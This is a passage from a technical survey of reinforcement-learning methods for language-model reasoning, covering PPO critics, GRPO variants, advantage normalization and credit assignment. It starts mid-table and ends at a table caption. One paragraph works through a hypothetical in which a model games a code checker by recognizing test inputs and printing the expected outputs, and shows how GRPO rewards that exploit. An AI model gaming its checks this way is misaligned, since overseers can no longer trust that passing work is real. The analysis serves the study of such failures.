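| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |
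| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | not part of the method | 45 |

The runs in the first column limited responses to about 8,000 tokens. With twice that limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, reflects more than the use of a critic. For example, VAPO also adds an imitation loss on correct responses, and its score was six points lower without it.

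Even with a length-dependent λ, the final reward may have almost no direct effect on the early tokens, which then still depend on the critic. The reward's weight at the first token is about e^(−1/α) whatever the response length, which is about two parts in a billion for α = 0.05. At that α, the change stretches the critic's horizon from about 20 tokens to about 5% of the response.

VC-PPO did best with the policy's λ slightly below 1, which leaves some bias in the advantage estimates. With the critic trained at λ = 1, Yuan and colleagues got 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1. Relying partly on a pretrained critic evidently reduced noise enough to outweigh the bias it added.

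### How accurate critics are

Researchers can check a critic by letting the policy finish the same partial response many times and counting the successes. *VinePPO* (2024), which proposes using such samples instead of a critic, ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step and counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the measured success rate. Accuracy rose during training, but only to 65%. The critic often rated hopeless states as good, and its errors grew toward the end of the reasoning.

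Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, tested whether a critic improves on the prompt's average reward as a predictor. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic for it, and evaluated the critic on about 5,000 intermediate states from 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems new to the critic, its average error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the average reward of 40 responses. Training the critic on the same problems reduced its error only to 0.152. Part of each error is measurement noise, because each reference value came from only 20 continuations. Still, the critic's predictions clustered tightly around the prompt's average, so it had learned how hard each problem was and very little about how a particular solution was going.

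Credit for single steps depends on changes in value, and critics are worse at predicting these changes. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction of predicted and measured changes between points along a response. A PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, while random guessing would get 50%. In one solution, the model wrongly declared x = 0 to be the only answer. The measured chance of success fell by 0.99 at that step, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

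Wang and colleagues then built a critic that predicts how much each token changes the log-odds of success. For a 0-or-1 reward, this change is the logarithm of a ratio, the token's probability in responses that succeed divided by its probability in those that fail. The critic outputs one number per token and adds these up to get the log-odds. Two models trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than with PPO. In a controlled comparison with a frozen policy, however, it predicted the direction of the change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. This improvement is so small that it is hard to attribute the whole gain over PPO to accurate credit for individual steps.

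### Repairing the critic

Making the critic larger does not fix its errors. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed policy. The errors were similar at all sizes and varied widely between repetitions. The paper's theoretical explanation is that an ordinary critic computes its estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and working out whether a partial solution will succeed can require more sequential computation than that.

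The alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reasons in writing about the partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. The prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value is a prediction about one particular policy. In training, the critic receives a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the actual outcome and v is the critic's prediction. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a squared error of 0.051 on this task, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, so a strong general model is not enough. When picking the best of eight possible next segments, GenAC succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% expected by chance.

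The effect on the policy was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks after training with GenAC, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but its lead had nearly vanished by the end. GenAC uses about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

Repairs to the training recipe take less compute. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested such repairs on 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve sometimes, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. They first replaced PPO's clip with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability. Training was then stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99, which they kept as a stress test for the critic.

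One cause was that the critic could predict values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting its output to that range removed the extreme predictions. Another cause was training the critic on targets that contained its own earlier predictions. The critic appeared to explain nearly all the variation in its targets because it was largely predicting itself, while policy training remained unstable. Using the final reward as the target made both the training and the measure of explained variation more trustworthy.

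Qi and colleagues also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a fixed spread. Near the end of training the true advantages are small, so rescaling mostly magnifies estimation error. Last, they used a length-dependent λ with α = 0.4, which gives the final reward a weight of about 8% at the first token. The full recipe, which needs only one response per prompt, beat a critic-free method that sampled 16 per prompt, both on a set of 40,300 problems and in one of two tests with 30-billion-parameter models. The two methods were about equal in the other test. The comparisons matched the total number of responses but did not include the computation for the critic.

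The critic is used only in training, so it can be given information that the policy lacks, such as the reference answer. At λ = 1, this does not change the average update as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being scored. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) found that such a critic beat an ordinary one in all four of its experiments. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to evaluate a move.

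### Dropping the critic or keeping it

GRPO's group average can replace the critic. It needs no second network or pretraining and makes no systematic prediction errors, and ordinary critics have often been hardly more accurate. A reason to keep the critic is that the average requires several responses per prompt and cannot distinguish a good step from a bad one in the same response.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their analysis describes each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient, so it measures bias in direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of single-sample updates relative to the squared length of the average one. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the update and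 the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while a critic-free method has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 16 responses per batch, the cosines are about 0.30 and 0.13, so the critic-based estimate points closer to the right direction despite its bias. The cosines are equal at 1,500 responses, and at 10,000 they are about 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it.

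The training runs followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best PPO variant led GRPO by about 2 to 3 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO led the PPO variant that relied most on bootstrapping and tied with the other PPO variants. On longer command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all methods tied at 2,048. The command-line results come from a single training run per setting.

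On the command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Those estimates leave out roughly 50 hours of critic pretraining, but PPO still used less computation with that time included. At the largest batch size, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

A critic that predicts rewards better does not always produce a better policy. In the mathematics runs of Wei and colleagues, a critic given the solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic without it. The policies trained with the two critics differed by less than one point in accuracy on held-out problems. The critics predicted rewards almost equally well near the start of a response, and the gap between them widened toward the end, when few decisions remain for better credit to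 influence.

These results support using a critic when responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate and batches are small, provided that engineers pretrain the critic on real outcomes and keep λ close to 1. It is still unsettled how close λ should be. In simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between λ = 1 and the lightest bootstrapping they tested. On reasoning puzzles, Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1, but they ran each setting only twice.

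An ordinary critic can also do worse than no critic, as it did on Sudoku in experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues. They suggest mixing the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group. Training starts with the group average and shifts weight to the critic to the extent that the critic predicts rewards better. The mixture did better than the ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried. It did better than the group average on two of them, equally well on one and worse on Sudoku.

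## Group-relative advantages and which prompts dominate training

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a baseline computed from the responses themselves. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The same calculation determines how much each prompt contributes to training, and later variants of GRPO differ mainly in how much weight they give each prompt.

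### From a group of responses to an advantage

For each prompt, GRPO takes these steps:

1. The current policy writes G responses.
2. A reward model or a checking program gives each response i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, so that Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.
4. Every token of response i receives the advantage Âᵢ.
5. The policy takes a step on PPO's clipped objective, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model.

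*DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model using 64 responses per question and a reward model. Later projects usually sample 8 or 16 responses and use a program that marks each answer right or wrong. GRPO also averages the objective over the tokens of each response, a separate choice that affects response length.

Because the group mean includes the response being scored, it is not a strictly valid baseline, but the damage is slight. Let bᵢ be the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. The group's rewards add up to rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, and therefore

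rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (rᵢ − bᵢ).

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an unbiased method, uses rᵢ − bᵢ as its advantage. Subtracting the full group mean instead scales every advantage by a constant, 7/8 for a group of eight, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, conclude that only the division by σ changes the objective.

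### One success among eight

With rewards of 0 and 1 and k successes in the group, μ is k/G and σ is √(k(G − k))/G. Each success then gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). For a group of eight:

| Successes | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | Mean subtracted only: success, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875, −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 |
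| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25, −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125, −0.875 |

The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in magnitude. In a group with one success and seven failures, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

Suppose the task is to write a program, and only one of eight responses passes, by exploiting a flaw in the checker: it recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. All its tokens get +2.65, while the seven honest attempts get −0.38 each. If the trick spreads to seven of the eight responses, an honest attempt that fails gets −2.65. Once all eight use it, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. On a prompt that the model usually solves honestly, a group might have seven successes, and a response that uses the trick then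 gets only +0.38, the same as an honest solution. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on prompts where honest attempts fail.

*DeepSeekMath* acknowledged that such algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, and noted that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps.

Lucky guesses benefit in the same way. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-option question with 16 responses. Random guessing would produce four correct answers on average. If only one response is correct, the group has done worse than chance, yet that response gets an advantage of 3.87. The paper's alternative, SignBalance, gives correct responses the same weight however rare they are. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO.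 Nearly all the gain came from the four benchmarks whose answers are drawn from a small set. However, DAPO, which also divides by σ, averaged 36.3% in the same comparison, so the large weight on rare successes may not be why GRPO scored lower.

### How strongly each prompt pushes

The advantages of single responses do not show how much a prompt contributes in total. Write s₊ for the average of ∇log π over the successful responses and s₋ for the average over the failed ones. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the update from one prompt is

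(1/G) [ k(1 − k/G) s₊ − (G − k)(k/G) s₋ ] = (k(G − k)/G²)(s₊ − s₋) = σ² (s₊ − s₋).

GRPO divides each advantage by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass/fail rewards, this makes the group's average update σ (s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and failed responses. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The update points from the failed responses toward the successful ones and is scaled by how much the rewards vary within the group.

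Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division by σ, along with the averaging over response length. Their method is called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", and its updates scale with σ². For a group of eight, the multipliers are:

| Successes | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) | GRPO divided by Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
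| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

Liu and colleagues write that GRPO gives extra weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, while Bay and Yearick write that evenly split groups get the most weight. The table shows that these claims are compatible. The first compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, as in the last column, and the second is about the GRPO column alone. A group with one success has 66% of the multiplier of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO, so GRPO narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it.

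The multiplier equals the length of the update only if s₊ − s₋ has length one, as it does in Bay and Yearick's one-parameter example policy. In a language model, the length of s₊ − s₋ differs between prompts. When only one response succeeds, s₊ comes from that response alone, so its direction is especially noisy.

### The objective each method climbs

Averaged over many samples, the gradient of a prompt's pass rate p is p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋). In a large group σ² approaches p(1 − p), so Dr. GRPO climbs the pass rate itself. GRPO's update approaches the same gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that this is the gradient of a different objective,

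F(p) = 2 arcsin √p,

because the derivative of F is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest at one half. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 11% adds 0.48 to it, while raising one from 45% to 55% adds 0.20. The plain pass rate counts both as 0.10.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the difference between them matters when prompts compete for the same weights or training stops early. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's pass rate from 5% to 6% and lower another's from 50% to 48%. The update would lower the average pass rate, and with it Dr. GRPO's objective. It would raise GRPO's objective, because one percentage point at 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. GRPO's objective would also rise if the first prompt's pass rate went from 95% to 96% instead.

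That last preference is hard to justify if the goal is to solve new problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive the weights for other objectives in the same way, including pass@k and a version of GRPO that multiplies each update by 1 − p. The table gives the weight of a small increase in a prompt's pass rate under each objective.

| Objective | At 5% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
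| Arcsine (GRPO) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| GRPO multiplied by 1 − p | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

GRPO's symmetric weighting resembles the pass@8 weighting only for hard prompts, because pass@8 gives almost no weight to further training on prompts the model usually solves.

Small groups weaken the arcsine weighting. In a group of eight, the ratio of σ to σ² never exceeds 3.02, and it averages 2.12 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate. Relative to Dr. GRPO, GRPO can therefore favor a prompt with a very high or very low pass rate over a 50% prompt by a factor of at most 1.43. For a 5% prompt the factor is 1.33, compared with 2.3 in the large-group formula. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 69 responses for a 5% prompt to reach 95% of its large-group update, and 11 for a 50% prompt.

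Big-Math contains 215,608 mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. According to the formulas, with large groups, problems in this dataset with success rates below 10% or above 90% would provide 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

The simulation treated each problem as a separate policy with a single parameter. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Some of that gap may be due to speed, because at the same learning rate GRPO's steps are at least twice as large for every mixed group. The simulation also leaves out competition between prompts for shared weights, which is where the two objectives would differ most.

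Experiments with language models have not shown a clear benefit either way. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues removed both normalizers together, and they expected its most visible result, shorter incorrect responses, from the change to length averaging. In the eight-benchmark comparison by Wang, Basu and colleagues, GRPO averaged 34.24% and Dr. GRPO 34.23%. RLOO scored 34.75%, although its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor, so a half-point difference between estimators in that experiment could easily be noise.

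### Unanimous groups

If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero. For independent responses this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A group of eight has under a 1% chance of being unanimous when the prompt's pass rate is 50%, a 43% chance when it is 10%, and a 92% chance when it is 1%. Bay and Yearick averaged this formula over the Big-Math success rates and estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, compared with 59% of groups of 4, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%.

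These percentages describe one model on one collection of problems, and the share changes as the model learns. The formula also treats the 11.2% of problems that Llama solved in none or all of its 64 attempts as if they would always give unanimous results. Some would not, since Llama would fail all 64 attempts about half the time on a problem with a true pass rate of 1%.

When every response in a group receives the same reward, the computation used to generate the group is wasted, and GRPO doesn't correct flaws the responses share. For example, if all eight responses are wrong for the same reason, GRPO does nothing to discourage the error.

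*DAPO* (2025) reduces this waste by sampling prompts and discarding unanimous groups until the batch contains 512 prompts with mixed groups of 16 responses each. Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the AIME 2024 competition. Four other changes raised the score to 42%, and adding the filter last raised it to 50%. The techniques were added in only one order, so the eight-point gain measures what the filter contributes on top of the other changes.

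Filtering does not change the relative weight GRPO gives each prompt. A unanimous group contributes zero to the update, so replacing it with a mixed group from another prompt makes the average update larger and less noisy without changing its expected direction. If 44% of groups are unanimous, the average update grows by a factor of about 1.8. Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed would change the relative weights. It would triple the expected contribution of a prompt with a 5% pass rate, because only about a third of that prompt's groups are mixed. Bay and Yearick seem to have simulated DAPO in this second way, which would help explain why it learned fastest on hard problems in their simulation, though it used 3.5 times as many samples.

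Another option is to vary the number of responses by prompt, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) does. If a group of eight responses to a prompt would probably all get the same reward, that prompt can then receive more attempts.

### A bias that holds only in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at mixed groups and compare each response's advantage with the one it would get if the baseline were the true pass rate. On hard prompts, a mixed group's mean is on average too high because the group contains at least one success, so correct answers receive too little credit. On easy prompts, the mean is on average too low, and incorrect answers receive too small a penalty.

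The same paper states that the estimate is unbiased when averaged over all groups. Both can be true, for example with a prompt pass rate of 5%, groups of eight, and no division by σ.

| Average advantage | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| With the true pass rate as baseline | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| In mixed groups | +0.83 | −0.145 |
| In all-wrong groups | – | 0 |
| Over all groups | +0.83 | −0.044 |

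In mixed groups, failures get almost three times the penalty they would get from the true baseline, but about two thirds of the groups are unanimous and their failures get no penalty. Over all groups, the average advantages of successes and failures are both exactly 7/8 of their true values, the same factor that separates mean-centering from RLOO. This factor is the same for every pass rate, so the bias in mixed groups does not make the average update underweight hard prompts. DAPO's filter does not change this, since it increases every prompt's contribution by the same factor.

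Yang and colleagues nevertheless tested a correction, HA-DW, which compares each group's pass rate with the model's recent overall accuracy. In groups below that level, it gives correct responses more weight and incorrect ones less, and in groups above that level it does the opposite. Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On MATH500, the gain came from the hard problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

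These gains do not depend on estimating the bias accurately. When Yang and colleagues replaced the tracked accuracy with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, the 4-billion-parameter model still averaged 47.8% to 48.1%, keeping most of the improvement. The simplest explanation is that giving more weight to unusual outcomes helped in these runs. SignBalance, which removes the extra weight on rare successes, also beat GRPO, though with a much smaller model and on benchmarks that included multiple-choice questions. Since opposite corrections can both add two or three points, such gains are weak evidence for either theory of what is wrong with GRPO.

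### Scaling by the batch or by past rewards

An algorithm can also keep the standard deviation but compute it over more data. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose two versions of this in *REINFORCE++*. The basic version needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. The version with a group baseline first subtracts each group's mean, then applies the batch-wide normalization.

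In a large batch, the standard deviation of the advantages is nearly the same constant for every response. The version with a group baseline therefore weights prompts by σ², as Dr. GRPO does, and optimizes the ordinary pass rate. This constant shrinks during training as more groups have responses that are all correct or all wrong, and dividing by it then enlarges the updates from the groups that remain mixed.

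On average, the basic version also increases the pass rate, but its single-sample updates behave differently. Suppose half the responses in a batch are correct. Each correct response then gets +1 and each incorrect one −1, regardless of the prompt. Nearly every update therefore reinforces the sampled response on a prompt the model solves 95% of the time, and makes it less likely on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time. The single baseline is low for easy prompts and high for hard ones. In the bandit problems of Chung and colleagues, a low baseline made the policy commit early and a high one kept it exploring.

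A standardized advantage in a group of G responses cannot exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight, whatever the rewards are. One of Hu and colleagues' objections to GRPO, that the advantage explodes as σ approaches zero, is therefore overstated. The real danger is that trivial differences between graded rewards can produce large advantages. If seven responses score 0.700 and one scores 0.701, the last gets the full +2.65, just as it would if it were the only correct answer. Normalizing over the batch keeps such differences small.

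The REINFORCE++ experiments mostly favor batch-wide normalization. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1% and GRPO 55.7%. On mathematics with Python tools, the version with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%, although that version also used a different form of KL penalty. In the most extreme test, the model trained on only 30 problems from AIME 2024. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and REINFORCE++ 71%. On the AIME 2025 problems, GRPO scored 0% with one attempt and 0.4% with 16, while REINFORCE++ scored 2.5% and 40%. In a test of general chat, REINFORCE++ tied with GRPO while using one response per prompt instead of four. The two also tied in the eight-benchmark comparison described above.

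The reference data can also come from earlier in training. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, group users by their preferences and keep a running mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ of the rewards for each cluster of users. The resulting advantage is related to GRPO's by

(rᵢ − μₚ)/σₚ = (σ/σₚ) Âᵢ + (μ − μₚ)/σₚ.

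The last term is the same for every response in a group. It is positive when the group does better than the cluster's past average, so a group whose responses all earn the same reward still produces an update. If all eight responses earn 1 and the cluster's past rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, each response gets an advantage of +1. On-policy, a baseline from past rewards does not bias the average update, but it ignores differences in difficulty between prompts in the same cluster, which adds noise.

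On a task where the model chooses a user's next film from four options, this method reached 65.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 63.8%. The division by σₚ and the signal from unanimous groups are more likely reasons for the difference than the paper's explanation, which is that the method treats users whose preferences are harder to satisfy more fairly. Every response in a GRPO group is written for the same user, so the group's mean already adjusts for that user's typical reward. Training with a single cluster for all users, which amounts to REINFORCE++, gave lower rewards than training with ten clusters.

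The estimators treat a group of eight failures as follows, assuming that the batch and the past rewards contain some successes:

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Effect of eight failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | mean of the other responses | nothing | none |
| GRPO | group mean | group standard deviation | none |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing | none |
| DAPO | group mean | group standard deviation | replaced by another prompt |
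| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | group mean, then batch mean | batch standard deviation | almost none |
| REINFORCE++ | batch mean | batch standard deviation | lowers all eight |
| Personalized GRPO | past mean for similar users | past standard deviation for similar users | lowers all eight |

### Estimators in published recipes

Researchers still commonly divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of mathematics and coding, did this with groups of eight, using TRL, a widely used open-source training library. DAPO's released recipe also keeps the division.

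Larger comparisons tend to favor batch-level normalization over group-level normalization. Hu and colleagues report that ScaleRL, a 2025 project, compared the two in ablation experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch-level normalization "slightly superior in both compute efficiency and final performance". They cite two other 2025 projects with similar results. One found that using the batch's standard deviation worked better than using the group's, and the other found that group-wise normalization lost accuracy when training cut off long responses, while batch-wise normalization stayed stable.

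This evidence comes from research code and openly described experiments, so it does not establish which estimator the leading laboratories use for their current models. *DAPO* stated in 2025 that the developers of the best reasoning models were concealing key details of their training. A model whose recipe is unknown may not share GRPO's heavier weighting of very easy and very hard prompts, or its lack of updates from groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

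## The same credit for every token, and finer alternatives

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for training with a single final reward and no discounting. The update therefore strengthens the preamble and filler of a successful response as much as the step in the middle that made it succeed, and it weakens the correct steps of a response that failed because of one slip. Feng, in *Training LLMs using RL*, compares this to teaching a child mathematics by marking only the answer box.

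*TRIAGE* (2026) describes a case from WebShop, a simulated online store. A model completed a purchase in 13 steps, five of which were clicks on options it had already selected. GRPO gives those five clicks the same positive credit as the step that buys the item.

### Why the errors average out

Suppose a model solves a word problem in three steps. First it sets up an equation, which it gets right half the time. Then, half the time, it writes "let me think carefully", which has no effect. Finally, it solves the equation. It reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a correct setup and 20% of the time after a wrong one, when a second error cancels the first. With the overall pass rate of 50% as the baseline, every step of a correct response gets +0.5 and every step of an incorrect one gets −0.5.

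| Choice | Share of responses that succeed | Average credit | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct setup | 80% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Wrong setup | 20% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Filler phrase | 50% | 0 | 0 |

One in five responses with a correct setup fails, and the update then penalizes the setup. Over many samples the average is still right, because the random effects of the later steps cancel. The credit for the last step is 0.3 too high after a correct setup and 0.3 too low after a wrong one. For a given setup, this error is the same for every possible last step, so, like a baseline, it doesn't change the average update.

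With few samples, the luck does not cancel completely. With eight responses per update, a learning rate of 0.1, and roughly constant probabilities, 100 updates raise the logit of the correct setup by about 1.5 and typically shift the logit of the filler phrase by 0.09 in either direction. That shift is harmless for one phrase, but a long response contains thousands of incidental choices, and among 1,000 of them the largest drift would be about 0.3. Since these choices don't affect the reward, training doesn't correct the drift, and the model can acquire useless habits.

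Useful steps with small effects are also hard to detect. If a step raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it must appear in about 2,500 responses before its accumulated credit matches the typical noise. *VinePPO* found that most individual reasoning steps had almost no effect on the chance of success, so most of the credit they receive under GRPO is noise. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) notes that, in the worst case, the variance of the whole update grows with the square of the response's length.

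### Dividing the loss by length

GRPO also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one.

Suppose the model has made a fatal error and is equally likely to finish quickly or to keep writing. The average penalty at that point is −0.0055. Relative to this average, the token that leads to the short answer has an advantage of −0.0045, and the token that leads to the long one has an advantage of +0.0045. The update therefore favors writing more, although both answers are wrong.

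More generally, let p be the prompt's pass rate and v the chance of success from some point in the response. If length does not affect success, the average credit for a continuation of total length L is proportional to (v − p)/L. This is a penalty when v is below p and a bonus when v is above p, and both shrink as L grows. The policy therefore learns to continue in the first case and stop in the second, which makes wrong answers longer and right ones shorter.

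Two 2025 repairs give every token in a group the same weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Here is the weight per token for the two wrong answers, treating them as the whole group and using 1,000 as the constant:

| Loss divided by | 100-token answer | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own length (GRPO) | −0.01 | −0.001 |
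| A constant (Dr. GRPO) | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO) | −0.0009 | −0.0009 |

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that its responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses to the test problems substantially shorter. They found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. Longer responses during such training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

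*DAPO* adopted its repair partly because dividing by length penalized long stretches of gibberish and repetition too weakly. The repair raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%, but response length grew more steadily with it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also links the bias to training on incorrect responses. In its experiments, a simpler method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone.

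### Fresh continuations from each step

Weighting every token equally still doesn't identify which step caused the outcome. Repeated continuations of a partial response, which researchers also use to check critics, can measure this during training. *VinePPO* generates nine continuations from the start of every reasoning step. The change in their success rate from the start of one step to the start of the next is the first step's advantage, which all its tokens share. *VinePPO* uses the continuations only to measure values, not as training examples.

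The estimate is unbiased with any number of continuations, but it is noisy. At a true success rate of 50%, nine continuations give a typical error of 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a typical error of 0.24. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

A ten-step solution needs 90 continuations, so each training iteration took up to five times as long as in PPO for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. Even so, the better credit let the smaller model reach PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO needed, and the larger model in about two thirds.

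This method requires the ability to return to an intermediate state. In mathematics, researchers can do this by feeding the partial text back to the model. Zhang (2026) warns in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, that this does not restore an outside environment, such as a website or a file system, to its earlier condition. If researchers restore the full state and try both actions from it, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Zhang shows with a small example that without full restoration, records of text, actions and outcomes may not reveal even whether the effect is positive or negative.

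Every continuation ends with the real check, so a step cannot get credit just for looking good, though it can still get credit for exploiting a flaw in the checker. However, a sound approach that the current policy cannot yet carry out receives a penalty, because it lowers the chance of success.

### Segments and trees

Measuring the chance of success at fewer points in a response requires fewer continuations. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a response at tokens the model gave a low probability, since the chance of success is most likely to change there. It applies each segment's advantage only to these low-probability tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Measuring after every two such tokens was only slightly better than measuring after every five, but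 measuring after every hundred was much worse.

Much of that gain required no continuations. When Guo and colleagues kept GRPO's uniform advantage but applied it only to the low-probability tokens, accuracy rose to 53.6%. The segment method without this restriction reached 55.0%. Both changes seem to remove much of the same noise.

For longer responses, the method uses a tree. The model writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 216 complete responses. The value of a branch is the average of the branches below it, and its advantage is calculated by comparing that value with those of its siblings, which start from the same text. Unlike the continuations in *VinePPO*, every branch can also serve as training data. The tree estimates early decisions best, because each opening's value is averaged over 36 complete responses.

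The table gives the share of MATH500 problems solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained with responses limited to 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens:

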